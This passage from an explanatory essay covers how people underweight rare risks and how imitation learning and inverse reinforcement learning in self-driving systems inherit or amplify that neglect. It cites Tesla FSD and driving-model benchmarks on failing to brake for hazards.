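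If extreme outcomes come to mind too easily and rare outcomes too seldom, the two tendencies should have opposite effects on how people weigh a rare disaster. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested this with 241 students, who chose repeatedly between doors and saw the outcomes of both. For one group, the rare outcome was also the best or worst in the whole game, while for the other it was 0, in the middle of the range. The two options in each pair had the same average payoff.

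| Rare outcome (10%) | Safe door | Risky door | Chose the risky door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 40, the worst in the game | Lose 4 | 90% nothing, 10% lose 40 | 79.1% |
| Win 40, the best in the game | Win 4 | 90% nothing, 10% win 40 | 24.4% |
| 0, after frequent wins | Win 36 | 90% win 40, 10% nothing | 91.3% |
| 0, after frequent losses | Lose 36 | 90% lose 40, 10% nothing | 6.7% |

If students underweighted rare outcomes, most should have chosen the risky door in the first and third rows and the safe door in the others, and they did. The effect was weaker when the rare outcome was also the best or worst in the game. When the rare outcome was the bad one, students took the risk about 12 percentage points less often if it was also the worst in the game. When it was the good one, they took the risk about 18 percentage points more often if it was also the best. Mason and colleagues conclude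 that the two biases add together and that rarity has a much larger effect than extremity.

They could reproduce the pattern with a model in which people recall three past rounds and are somewhat more likely to recall extreme outcomes. Without that greater chance of recalling extremes, the model predicts 73% for both the first and third rows, because 0.9³ is about 0.73.

The same adjustment lowers the earlier estimate that about nine in ten fleet managers would approve the shortcut after recalling 100 trips. If each crash were ten times as likely to come to mind as an ordinary trip, about 1% of recalled trips would be crashes, and about 37% of managers (0.99^100) would recall no crash and still approve the shortcut. But better recall of crashes doesn't help drivers who have never had one.

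### Overestimating the risk and taking it anyway

Barron and Yechiam's students mostly took a gamble whose danger they overestimated. At their average estimate of 27% for the loss of 20 points, the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points a round, while the safe button lost 3. Barron and Yechiam attribute this to two separate processes. Rare events stand out in memory, which inflates the estimate, while choices depend on a few recalled outcomes, which usually don't include the rare one. The pattern also appears when the rare event is a gain. In another experiment, 20 students chose between a 15% chance of winning 18 points and a sure 2.7. All of them overestimated the chance of winning, but they chose the gamble only 23% of the time in the second half of the experiment.

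Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, think that people's choices are consistent with their beliefs, but that their beliefs about how the game works are wrong. Most people assume that losses follow a pattern and try to guess when the next one is due. Suppose a student puts the chance of a loss at 5% in seven rounds out of ten and at 70% in the other three. The average estimate is 24.5%, far too high. But the gamble is worth taking whenever the estimate is below 15%, so the student takes it in the seven rounds with the low estimate. Comparing the average estimate with the 70% rate of taking the gamble makes the student look inconsistent, even though each choice fits the estimate for that round.

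In Szollosi and colleagues' data, the estimates and the choices both changed with the number of rounds since the last loss. For 77% of participants, some form of pattern-seeking fitted the estimates better than a constant guess did. For 83%, a higher estimate went with a lower chance of taking the gamble on that round. At the end, participants recalled seeing about 15 losses on average, when the true number was 18. This slight undercount fits poorly with the idea that rare events are overrepresented in memory. These results also mean that an expert can recall past accidents fairly accurately, overestimate the danger on the next job, and still make a choice that looks careless.

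Paying people for accurate estimates brought their estimates closer to the true risk of 15% but did not make them more careful. In the largest experiment, people paid for both estimates and choices took the gamble more often than people paid for choices alone. People who had overestimated the risk had more reason to gamble once their estimates improved, and many of those who gave steady estimates put the risk below 15%.

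Barron and Yechiam's finding about suicide bombings came from a questionnaire that Israeli students answered in 2002. On a scale from 1 to 5, one group rated their caution at 3.56 on the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a quiet day. Another group rated the chance of an attack at 2.21 after a fatal attack and 3.52 after a quiet day. Attacks were almost twice as likely on the day after an attack as after a quiet day, but there were so few attacks that the difference could be chance. The students' caution fitted the attack record better than their stated beliefs did. But the answers were recollections, and nobody observed the students' behavior.

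### Professionals

The evidence above comes mostly from students who played for small sums and had an hour or less to gain experience. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) lists studies that apply the same methods to problems such as terrorism, law enforcement, safety and pandemics, but a laboratory task about safety can still use students as participants. Hertwig's doctors and parents, who read the same vaccine figures and reach different views, illustrate how the gap could arise in medicine, but doctors also differ from parents in many other ways, including their training and the fact that the child is not theirs.

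Prescribing records give more direct evidence. In 2006 Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues studied Ontario physicians who had a patient bleed badly while taking warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. These physicians then prescribed warfarin less often to other patients with the condition. Physicians did not noticeably change their prescribing after a patient who was not taking the drug had a stroke. So a single bad outcome can make professionals more cautious, as the hot stove effect predicts, particularly when their own action seems to have caused it. The study can't show whether the physicians had underweighted bleeding before the event or overweighted it afterwards.

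Near misses can strengthen the bias. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in simulated decisions about space missions that people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to accept the same hazard. These people tended to treat a near miss as a success rather than a warning. Similarly, the driver who skids on the shortcut but arrives safely may count it as one more good trip. Underweighting would then be worse than the models in the previous section imply, since those models assume that people at least remember crashes as crashes.

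The difference in probabilities is a larger obstacle to applying these experiments to experts than the difference in participants. Most rare events in the laboratory have a probability between 5% and 20%, while many safety failures have a probability closer to one in a million. Someone who faces a 5% event 100 times has a 0.6% chance of never seeing it. A professional who does ten risky jobs a day, 250 days a year, for 30 years does 75,000 of them. If each job has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the professional has about a 93% chance of retiring without having seen one. Experiments can't simply use probabilities that low, because if 1,000 people played 100 rounds each, there would be less than a 10% chance that the event happened to anyone.

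Small samples are therefore even more likely to miss one-in-a-million events, because almost nobody has experienced one. The size of the gap doesn't carry over to these events. The finding that people underweight events they have seen many times doesn't carry over either, because professionals have not seen these. If such an event affects their choices at all, it is mostly because someone told them about it.

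Experts learn about rare events from manuals, lectures, accident reports and colleagues' stories, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators far more often than they meet them in the air. Hertwig and Wulff treat description and experience as powerful but flawed ways to learn about risk, and most professionals have had both. Wulff and colleagues cite research in which the combination often led to better choices than either alone. But in the experiment that Erev described, people who had read the odds moved towards the gamble once they started to see results. A newly trained technician may follow the checklist because of the manual, but after ten uneventful years, the same technician's choices may reflect that experience instead.

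## What a cloned policy copies, with evidence from driving

Behavioural cloning copies what people did, regardless of what they had read in the manual. The training loss counts every recorded action equally, so the actions of a technician who has drifted from the checklist after ten uneventful years count as much as those of a colleague who still follows it.

A cloned policy can fail to account for a rare risk for three reasons. The experts may take the risk too often, so that the policy copies a bad choice. The recordings may contain very few situations where the risk matters. Or engineers may delete the accidents when they clean the data.

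### Copying what most people do

Suppose a company records its drivers at the fork where they choose between the shortcut and the long way round. If each driver relies on about 100 recalled trips, as in the earlier calculation, 90.5% of them take the shortcut. The fork looks the same every morning, so a clone learns to take the shortcut with a probability of 0.905.

The number of crashes then depends on how the engineers turn this probability into an action. A policy that picks actions at random according to their probabilities will take the shortcut about 905,000 times in a million mornings and crash about 905 times, as the drivers would. But engineers often have a policy always take its most probable action. That policy takes the shortcut on all million mornings and crashes about 1,000 times. The drivers who went the long way round are still in the training data, but they no longer affect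 what the policy does.

| How the policy picks an action | Share of mornings on the shortcut | Crashes per million mornings | Units lost per million mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with the learned probabilities | 90.5% | 905 | 3.62 million |
| At random, after squaring and rescaling the probabilities | 98.9% | 989 | 3.96 million |
| Always the most probable action | 100% | 1,000 | 4 million |

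The middle row shows what happens when engineers sharpen the probabilities with a "temperature" of 0.5, a common way to make a policy behave less erratically.

A cloned policy that always takes the most probable action exaggerates whatever the majority did, good or bad. If it were trained on the 2004 students who learned from experience, it would always choose the better option in Problem 1, where 88% of them did, and never in Problem 5, where 20% did.

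Policies with continuous outputs lose the careful minority's behavior in a different way. Suppose 199 of 200 drivers go through a junction at 5 miles per hour and one stops. A policy trained on squared error goes through at the average speed, 4.975 miles per hour.

People also change after a crash, whereas a finished policy stays the same unless engineers retrain it. Suppose 1,000 drivers each take the shortcut until their first crash and then give it up. Over 3,000 mornings, they will have about 950 crashes in total, because nobody crashes twice. Over the same period, 1,000 cars running a policy that always takes the shortcut will have about 3,000 crashes. The policy keeps taking the shortcut because it copied how the drivers behaved early on, when most of them had not yet crashed.

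Recording more drivers from the same company doesn't help, because it only brings the policy's probability closer to 0.905. If engineers added each driver's crash history to the inputs, the policy could learn that drivers who have crashed avoid the shortcut. But it would also learn that drivers with a clean record take it, so a new car, which also has one, would take it too.

### Stop signs

Tesla has described a similar case. In August 2023 Elon Musk livestreamed a drive in a Model S running version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said that almost none of the previous version's more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ code remained, and that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. The system had learned to drive from videos recorded by Teslas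 on the road.

Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, was also in the car and said that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. Even so, at one intersection during the drive, the car slowed but rolled over the painted line without stopping.

A policy that copied those drivers faithfully would stop at one sign in 200, and a policy that always took the most probable action would never stop, so Tesla would have needed some special training. Kothari's account doesn't describe that training. If engineers kept the same recordings and gave the full stops more weight, each stop would have to count 199 times as much as a roll for the policy to stop half the time, and almost 20,000 times as much for it to stop 99% of the time.

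The 0.5% figure comes from a remark on a livestream, and Kothari doesn't report how Tesla defined a stop. The share would be much higher if slowing to walking pace counted as a stop.

Before version 12, some Teslas rolled through stop signs because engineers had programmed them to, and Tesla recalled them in 2022. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* traces the function to software version 2020.40.4.10, which let cars go through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to Consumer Reports, the function worked only in clear visibility, when every road into the intersection had a speed limit below 30 miles per hour and the car detected no other cars, pedestrians or bicycles. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) covers 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla removed the function with a software update. Engineers could find and switch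 off this written rule, but in version 12 the tendency came from the training data, and they could only counteract it with more training.

The drivers' habit doesn't prove that they underweight the risk of a crash. Someone who rolls through an empty intersection with a clear view may be judging the danger correctly. If rolling gains 1 unit and a crash loses 5,000, rolling is better on average as long as it adds less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of a crash, and Tesla's figure doesn't measure that chance. Drivers may also roll because everyone else does, or because the police rarely fine them. Some may overestimate the danger and roll anyway, as Barron and Yechiam's students did with their gamble. To show underweighting, researchers would have to compare the crash rates of drivers who roll and drivers who stop at similar intersections, and weigh the difference against the time saved.

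The clone copies a driver's rolling stops whatever the reason for them. This could be dangerous when the driver had a good reason. If a driver rolls only after glancing down the side street, outward-facing cameras record the roll but not the glance, so the clone may learn to roll without checking.

The evidence doesn't support blaming copying for later problems with the same software. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2025 after reports that Teslas using FSD had run red lights or crossed into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, and 23 injuries. NHTSA doesn't discuss the cause, and at least some of the cars had stopped completely at the red light before driving on. Most people don't do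 that, so copying a common habit is an unlikely explanation for those cases.

### Situations that hardly appear in the recordings

A policy can also neglect a rare risk when every demonstrator handled it well. The training loss is an average over the recorded situations, so it can be written as

$$L(\pi) = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell(\pi, s)$$

where *d*(*s*) is the share of the recordings that show situation *s* and ℓ(π, *s*) is the policy's average loss there. A situation that makes up a thousandth of the recordings makes up a thousandth of the weight, even if it accounts for all the deaths.

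Suppose the driver takes the shortcut on clear mornings and sensibly avoids it in fog, and one recorded morning in 1,000 is foggy. A policy gives the driver's action a probability of 99% on clear mornings but only 1% on foggy ones. If training raises the probability on foggy mornings to 99%, the average loss falls by 0.0046. The loss falls by the same amount if training instead raises the probability on clear mornings from 99% to about 99.5% and doesn't change it on foggy ones. An engineer who watched only the loss could not tell whether the policy had learned what the driver does in fog or had become slightly more confident in clear weather.

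Kieto (2026) trained a driving policy for a small simulator project, described in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*. The training data came from 448 short recordings, mostly made by the simulator's own autopilot and cut into 236,882 overlapping windows of a quarter of a second each. Kieto balanced the recordings among left turns, right turns and straight driving, but 89% of the windows showed straight driving because a car spends most of a 30-second recording driving towards the junction or away from it. By the end of training, the error on left turns was about 2.6 times the error on straight driving. The brake was on in only 2.0% of the windows, so a policy that never braked would match the autopilot's brake pedal 98% of the time.

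The policy's own mistakes make the problem worse, because they can lead it into situations that nobody recorded. Kieto credits Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell with the standard result on this. Let ε be the chance that the clone makes a mistake at any one step, measured in situations the expert visited, and let *T* be the number of steps. If a mistake costs at most 1 per step, then the clone's expected total cost *J* satisfies

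$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + O(T^{2}\varepsilon)$$

where π\* is the expert. The square comes from what can follow a mistake. The chance that the clone's first mistake happens at step *t* is at most ε. After it, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, such as halfway off the road, and the training data contain nothing about what to do there. In the worst case, the clone then pays the full cost at every one of the remaining steps. Adding up these possibilities gives

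$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

Kieto's policy makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. If it makes one mistake in every 10,000 decisions and recovers from each immediately, it will average 0.12 bad steps in a one-minute drive, but if it never recovers, it could average as many as 72. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and roughly quadruples the second.

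This is a worst-case limit, and real policies may do much better. Kieto reports that his policy drove for hours without a collision and sometimes recovered from large deviations. However, it was the only car on the road, he did not test recovery systematically, and his recordings began with the car slightly off-centre, which may have given the policy some examples of how to correct its position.

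Good driving widens this kind of gap. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, for frames in which a car is still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. They found only a handful, because human drivers typically avoid getting into that position. Careful drivers slow down early enough to avoid braking hard, so the recordings show plenty of gentle slowing and almost no emergencies. Reckless drivers would provide more examples of emergencies, though probably not of how to handle them well.

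### Deleting the accidents

Engineers have a good reason to remove failures from their demonstrations. A cloned policy learns to copy every recorded action, so a recording that ends in a crash trains it to repeat whatever led to the crash.

Deleting the crashes, however, hardly changes the choice at the fork. If a million recorded mornings include 905,000 shortcuts and 905 crashes, deleting the crash recordings lowers the share of shortcuts from 90.50% to 90.49%. The policy wouldn't have learned from the crashes anyway, since its training doesn't use outcomes.

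The deletion makes the data worse for other uses. The shortcut's average result in the recordings was a loss of 4 units before the deletion, and afterwards it is a gain of 1 unit on every trip. The cleaned data will mislead an analyst who uses it to estimate the risk, or an algorithm that learns from outcomes, because it contains no trips on which the shortcut failed. The deletion also removes the only footage of a car that skids or of a driver who reacts too late. So filtering for quality can create a coverage gap even when the original recordings had none.

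Filters unrelated to safety can also remove unusual moments. Kieto labelled each frame as left, right or straight and kept a window only if one direction covered at least 60% of its frames. He did this to make his measurements cleaner, and he notes that it excluded some of the moments when a car enters a turn. The effect here must have been small, because a five-frame window can fail the test only if it contains all three directions. But those windows also have the most abrupt steering.

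A company might select drivers instead of trips. Musk said on the same livestream that good data matters a lot and that piling up mediocre driving doesn't help. But when accidents are rare, a company can learn little about a driver's quality from a clean record. Suppose the shortcut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash on each trip, half the drivers always take it and half never do, and the company keeps only those who have not crashed. After 100 trips each, 47.5% of the remaining drivers are still shortcut-takers. After 1,000 trips, the share is down to about 27%. This kind of selection therefore works if the records are long enough, but no driver's record is long enough for an accident with a one in a million chance per trip.

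### Six driving models and an object in the road

Policies trained on recordings with few emergencies should react weakly in an emergency. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested this on six recent driving models. Four are vision-language-action models, built by training an image-processing language model to plan a car's route. The other two are world-action models, built from video generators.

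Theodoridis and colleagues edited real recordings of ordinary driving to put a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car in the driver's path. They placed the object at the point the driver's car had reached 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later, so a car that drove as the human had would hit it. They drew the object and a shadow into each model's camera images, including the previous few frames, and left the images otherwise identical to the originals. They used 3,228 scenes from a public dataset called NAVSIM and 1,045 from a dataset published by NVIDIA, all at speeds between 5 and 40 km/h.

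For each pair of scenes, a model made one plan with the object in view and another without it. Theodoridis and colleagues then checked both plans against the object over four seconds. A plan was safe if the car caused no collision and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stayed on the drivable part of the road. The reaction score is the percentage of safe plans with the object in view minus the percentage without it. A model whose plans were unaffected by the object would score 0. The table gives the scores for NAVSIM scenes with the object 2 seconds ahead, which left the most time to react.

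| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

The bottom four models barely reacted. When they hit something, having the object in view reduced the collision speed by less than 2 km/h. With a crossing pedestrian in the scene, 34.9% of AutoVLA's plans differed by less than 5 cm on average from its plans for the empty road.

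NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models did better, although they had fewer cameras in the NAVSIM scenes than in training. In NVIDIA's own scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 reached +35.7 with a standing pedestrian 2 seconds ahead. This was the best result for any model, but 62% of the plans were still unsafe.

Unavoidable collisions explain little of these results. Theodoridis and colleagues calculated whether a car could avoid the object by braking at up to 8 m/s², roughly the limit for a passenger car on a dry road. The collision was unavoidable only in some scenes with the object half a second ahead, and leaving those out changed the scores by at most 0.2 points. The objects' artificial look probably doesn't explain the results either, since an ordinary object detector found 99.3% of them. Three of the models also did badly with real obstacles. In 308 unedited scenes with a real, nearly stationary vehicle ahead,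 the researchers changed only the speed they reported to the model. When the car was 1.5 seconds from the vehicle, at most 1% of each model's plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough.

For two of the models, developers had released a version from each training stage. In imitation learning, the models learned to match human drivers' routes. In a later reinforcement learning stage, developers rewarded them for high scores on NAVSIM's standard test of ordinary driving. ReCogDrive also had an earlier stage, in which its language model trained on a mix of driving tasks. The reaction scores below cover the 1,762 NAVSIM scenes with speeds under 20 km/h and the object 2 seconds ahead.

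| Model and stage | Standard driving score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, language model on driving tasks | 84.1 | +2.4 | +5.0 | +10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement | 90.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | +0.5 | +2.1 | +6.1 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement | 91.9 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +4.1 |

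The models got better at ordinary driving at every stage but worse at reacting to hazards, as one would expect if training improves common cases at the expense of rare ones. The largest drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because ReCogDrive's first version also used a different component from later versions to produce its plans. The drops for crossing pedestrians are tiny.

Theodoridis and colleagues then tried to teach ReCogDrive to brake. They first checked whether adding hazards to the reinforcement learning would work, and concluded that it was unlikely to. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries. They had the imitation-trained version produce 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes, and the training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes.

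So they wrote the right answers themselves. They kept the route that the human had driven and changed the speed along it so that the car stopped 1 metre before the object. A car travelling at speed *v*₀ that has a distance Δ*s* in which to stop needs a constant deceleration of

$$a = \min\left(\frac{v_0^{2}}{2\,\Delta s},\; 8\ \text{m/s}^2\right)$$

At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), an object 1.5 seconds ahead is 12.5 metres away. To stop a metre short of it, the car has to decelerate at about 3 m/s². If the object is only half a second ahead, the formula gives about 11 m/s², which is more than the car can manage, so the target is to brake as hard as possible and hit the object more slowly.

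They trained the model on 11,742 hazardous examples of this kind. A policy trained only on these could have learned to brake whenever it detected traces of image editing, so they added 11,742 examples with the same objects placed 4 metres to one side of the car's path, so that the human's route was still safe. They also mixed in the same number of ordinary recordings. They trained only the component that produces the plan, for 276 updates.

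| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction score in NAVSIM scenes, all four distances | +0.5 | +41.4 |
| Change in collision speed on seeing the object | −0.3 km/h | −9.9 km/h |
| Reaction score for animals, which the training never included | +0.1 | +28.1 |
| Safe plans in scenes with a real stationary vehicle | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Standard driving score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

Retraining did not make the model overly cautious. In the original scenes, its plans were at least 20% shorter than before in only 0.9% of cases.

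These results fit a gap in the training data much better than a bias in the drivers. People brake for pedestrians they see, so the policy is unlikely to have copied a willingness to hit them. Brief retraining on examples also repaired much of the failure, which suggests that the model lacked only the examples. The training targets came from a formula, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether recordings of human emergency braking would work as well. Each test covers one plan made at one moment, with three main kinds of object, and a car that replans several times a second might still react after that moment. In the scenes with real vehicles, 46% of the retrained model's plans were still unsafe.

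### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

The Alpamayo models write a sentence of reasoning before they plan a route. When a pedestrian was in the scene, they usually mentioned the pedestrian and wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but most of their plans didn't slow down enough. They did worse at describing the stationary car. Alpamayo 1.5 called it stationary in 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that training had led the models to treat vehicles ahead as moving by default.

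Cercola and colleagues tested the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator with obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead, and 58.1% of its plans went into the obstacle. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the camera images. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the classifier identified the one with the obstacle 99.8% of the time. The model's representation therefore contained information about the obstacle, but that information had little influence on the plan.

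The car's recent speed influenced the model's plan much more than the camera images did. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, mostly a parked car that needed no braking, the distance the model planned to travel had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. When Cercola and colleagues removed the speed history from the input, the planned distance changed about ten times as much as when they blanked out the cameras.

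The model failed even though it was able to brake. When the researchers used the obstacle's exact position to nudge the plans towards stopping in time as the model generated them, without retraining it, the share of plans that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. The failure persisted when the model could replan as it approached. In 24 simulated drives in which the car ahead stopped and the model had to brake, it hit the car 13 times without the nudge and never with it.

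A policy can learn this dependence on speed even if the people it copies have no bias. In ordinary driving, a car mostly keeps doing the same thing for the next few seconds, so a policy that continues at the current speed matches the human closely in nearly every recording. Earlier research cited by Cercola and colleagues found that planners can score surprisingly well on some standard tests using only the car's own motion. If the training data contained more emergencies, this habit would match the human drivers less often, which may be why retraining ReCogDrive worked.

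The written reasoning is also a poor guide to what the car will do. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models, for instance by replacing an instruction to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear. They compared each edit with a paraphrase that kept the meaning, to allow for the effect of rewording. Changing the meaning had a small effect on the route compared with blanking out the cameras. When Theodoridis and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with an order to stop immediately, the share of plans without a collision rose by 7 to 15 points, but more than half of the plans still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, none of their replacements made a difference of more than 2.6 points.

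### Comparing the policy with the person

To find out whether a policy inherited its neglect of a hazard, one has to look at how people behave near the same hazard. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They reversed the approach of Theodoridis and colleagues by taking real scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path and erasing the pedestrian. If a policy was using the pedestrian to make its plan, the plan should change.

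Yang and colleagues tested six policies in scenes where the plan a policy made without the pedestrian in view came too close to the pedestrian. They scored how much safer each policy's plan became when the pedestrian was in view, from 0 for no benefit to a maximum of 1. The policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10, while the route the human driver actually took scored 0.57. In a separate set of scenes, they looked at 787 cases in which a policy's plan would otherwise have come within a metre of the pedestrian. The plan changed enough to count as real avoidance in only 15 of these cases, or 1.9%.

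The human drivers left room for pedestrians and the policies mostly didn't, so the policies can't have learned this neglect by copying those drivers. The comparison is imperfect because Yang and colleagues couldn't erase the pedestrian for the human driver and had to compare the human's route with the policy's plan. Some of the policies were also trained on other data, one of them entirely in a simulator, so the drivers in these scenes weren't their demonstrators.

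Inherited underweighting is also hard to detect in responses to pedestrians, because a driver who can see a pedestrian isn't dealing with a rare event that may or may not happen. The bias should show up in choices such as whether to take the shortcut, where the danger is invisible and usually doesn't materialise. None of these driving studies measured how much weight the human drivers gave to such a danger, so they can't show how much of a person's underweighting a clone inherits.

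A laboratory task would make this simpler to measure. In the 2004 experiment, 72% of the students who learned by clicking took a gamble that lost 32 points one time in ten. A policy cloned from their final choices alone should take the gamble 72% of the time if it samples from its probabilities, and every time if it picks the most probable action. The more useful test would give the policy each student's draws as input, then offer it gambles with odds no student had faced. If it still chose as though rare losses were rarer than they are, it would have learned the students' habit of neglecting them and would apply it in situations nobody had recorded.

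## What goes wrong when costs are inferred from experts' choices

A clone is reliable only at forks that resemble the ones in its recordings. To handle other forks, engineers often use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the cost of a crash from the driver's choices. A machine given that cost can weigh it against the gains on any new road, but if the engineers are wrong about how the driver chooses, they will get the cost wrong too.

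### What taking the shortcut seems to reveal

Suppose the engineers know that the shortcut gains 1 unit and ends in a crash once in 1,000 trips, but not that a crash costs 5,000. Call the unknown cost *C*. If they assume that the driver is rational and knows the odds, the driver takes the shortcut only when it pays on average:

$$1 - \frac{C}{1000} > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C < 1000$$

So the highest cost they can infer is a fifth of the true one.

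Allowing for random errors doesn't help. In the noisy-expert model, the probability of taking the shortcut is σ((1 − *C*/1000)/λ), which is above one half only if *C* is below 1,000. If 90.5% of drivers take the shortcut, as the small-sample model predicts, the best fit is *C* = 1,000 × (1 − 2.25λ). The inferred cost is 775 if the noise level λ is 0.1. If λ is 1, it is about −1,250, and the engineers would conclude that drivers prefer crashing to not crashing.

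The machine then applies the wrong cost to roads on which nobody recorded a driver. Suppose each trip on a second road gains 5 units, and one trip in 500 ends in a crash. The road truly loses 5 units a trip on average, but at the inferred cost of 1,000 it appears to gain 3, so the machine takes it.

Engineers who have read some psychology might try to correct for human bias with prospect theory. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent for losses, 0.69, a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets a weight of about 0.0084. If a unit lost feels as bad as a unit gained feels good (no loss aversion), the condition becomes

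$$1 - 0.0084\,C > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C < \frac{1}{0.0084} \approx 119$$

The correction makes the estimate far worse because it treats the driver as someone who exaggerates the danger and goes anyway, which makes sense only if crashes are fairly trivial. Adding loss aversion makes the estimate worse still, lowering the ceiling to about 59 if losses count double.

In general the ceiling is 1/*w*, where *w* is the weight the driver gives to the crash.

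| Assumption about the driver | Weight on the crash | Highest cost that fits taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Overweights it, as people do with described odds | 0.0084 | 119 |
| Rational and informed | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Underweights it fivefold | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| Recalls no crash | 0 | No limit |

The figure of 119 comes from applying the formula well outside the range where it fits, so the direction of the result matters more than its size. There is also no agreed curve for experienced people that could replace the formula.

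Even engineers who knew exactly how drivers' memory worked could not work out how much a crash costs from the drivers' choices. If each driver recalls 100 trips, one recalled crash is enough to put them off the shortcut whenever a crash costs more than 100. The share taking the shortcut is then 90.5% whether a crash costs 200 or 5 million.

### A low cost or a low perceived probability

The driver's choice depends on the weight and the cost only through their product. A crash that costs 900 and gets its true weight of 0.001 produces the same recordings as one that costs 5,000 and gets a weight of 0.00018. Recording more mornings doesn't distinguish the two cases, and varying the gain only measures the product. If drivers abandon the shortcut once it gains less than 0.8, the product is 0.8, which fits a cost of 800 at the true weight or a cost of 5,000 at a weight of 0.00016.

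*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version. It splits a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and false beliefs. Engineers see only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

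Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such silly planners, because they are often the simplest. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The driver would then hate saving time, love crashing, and always pick the worst plan for getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that engineers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which they cannot get from behaviour alone.

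The claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones is a conjecture, supported by informal argument. Engineers can also dismiss, without much worry, the explanation that a driver loves crashing. It is harder to tell whether a driver sees a crash as only mildly bad or gives too little weight to the chance of one, because either could be true of an ordinary driver.

Some further data would help, given an assumption or two:

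- **Choices about certain harms.** If a driver would pay up to 5,000 to avoid a crash that is sure to happen, probability drops out and the cost is visible. This assumes that a crash feels equally bad in both settings.
- **Each driver's history.** If drivers quit the shortcut after a crash that cost what they expected, their weight on crashes has changed and their values have not. Without the histories, engineers who assume rational drivers would decide that some people mind crashes more than others.

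Asking drivers to estimate the odds is less useful than it sounds. The students in Barron and Yechiam's study overestimated the risk and gambled anyway. An engineer who trusted their estimate of 27%, and knew they were avoiding a sure loss of 3 points, would conclude that the gamble's possible loss was less than 3/0.27, or about 11 points, when it was really 20.

### Modelling a mistaken demonstrator

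Several methods replace the rational expert with a more human one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for false beliefs and for temptation. Their agent is a noisy expert, with α in place of 1/λ, that works out expected utility from its own beliefs. The agent also shrinks a reward *d* steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + *kd*), so nearby treats are hard to resist. The method infers everything about the agent at once:

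$$P(\theta\mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here θ bundles the agent's beliefs, utilities, planning style, *k* and α, and *a* is the sequence of observed actions.

In one test, an agent went out to eat three times and ended up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The full model, which accounts for temptation, gave a 59% probability that the agent really preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought it did. That 54% has a margin of 7 points either way, so the judges may have been evenly split.

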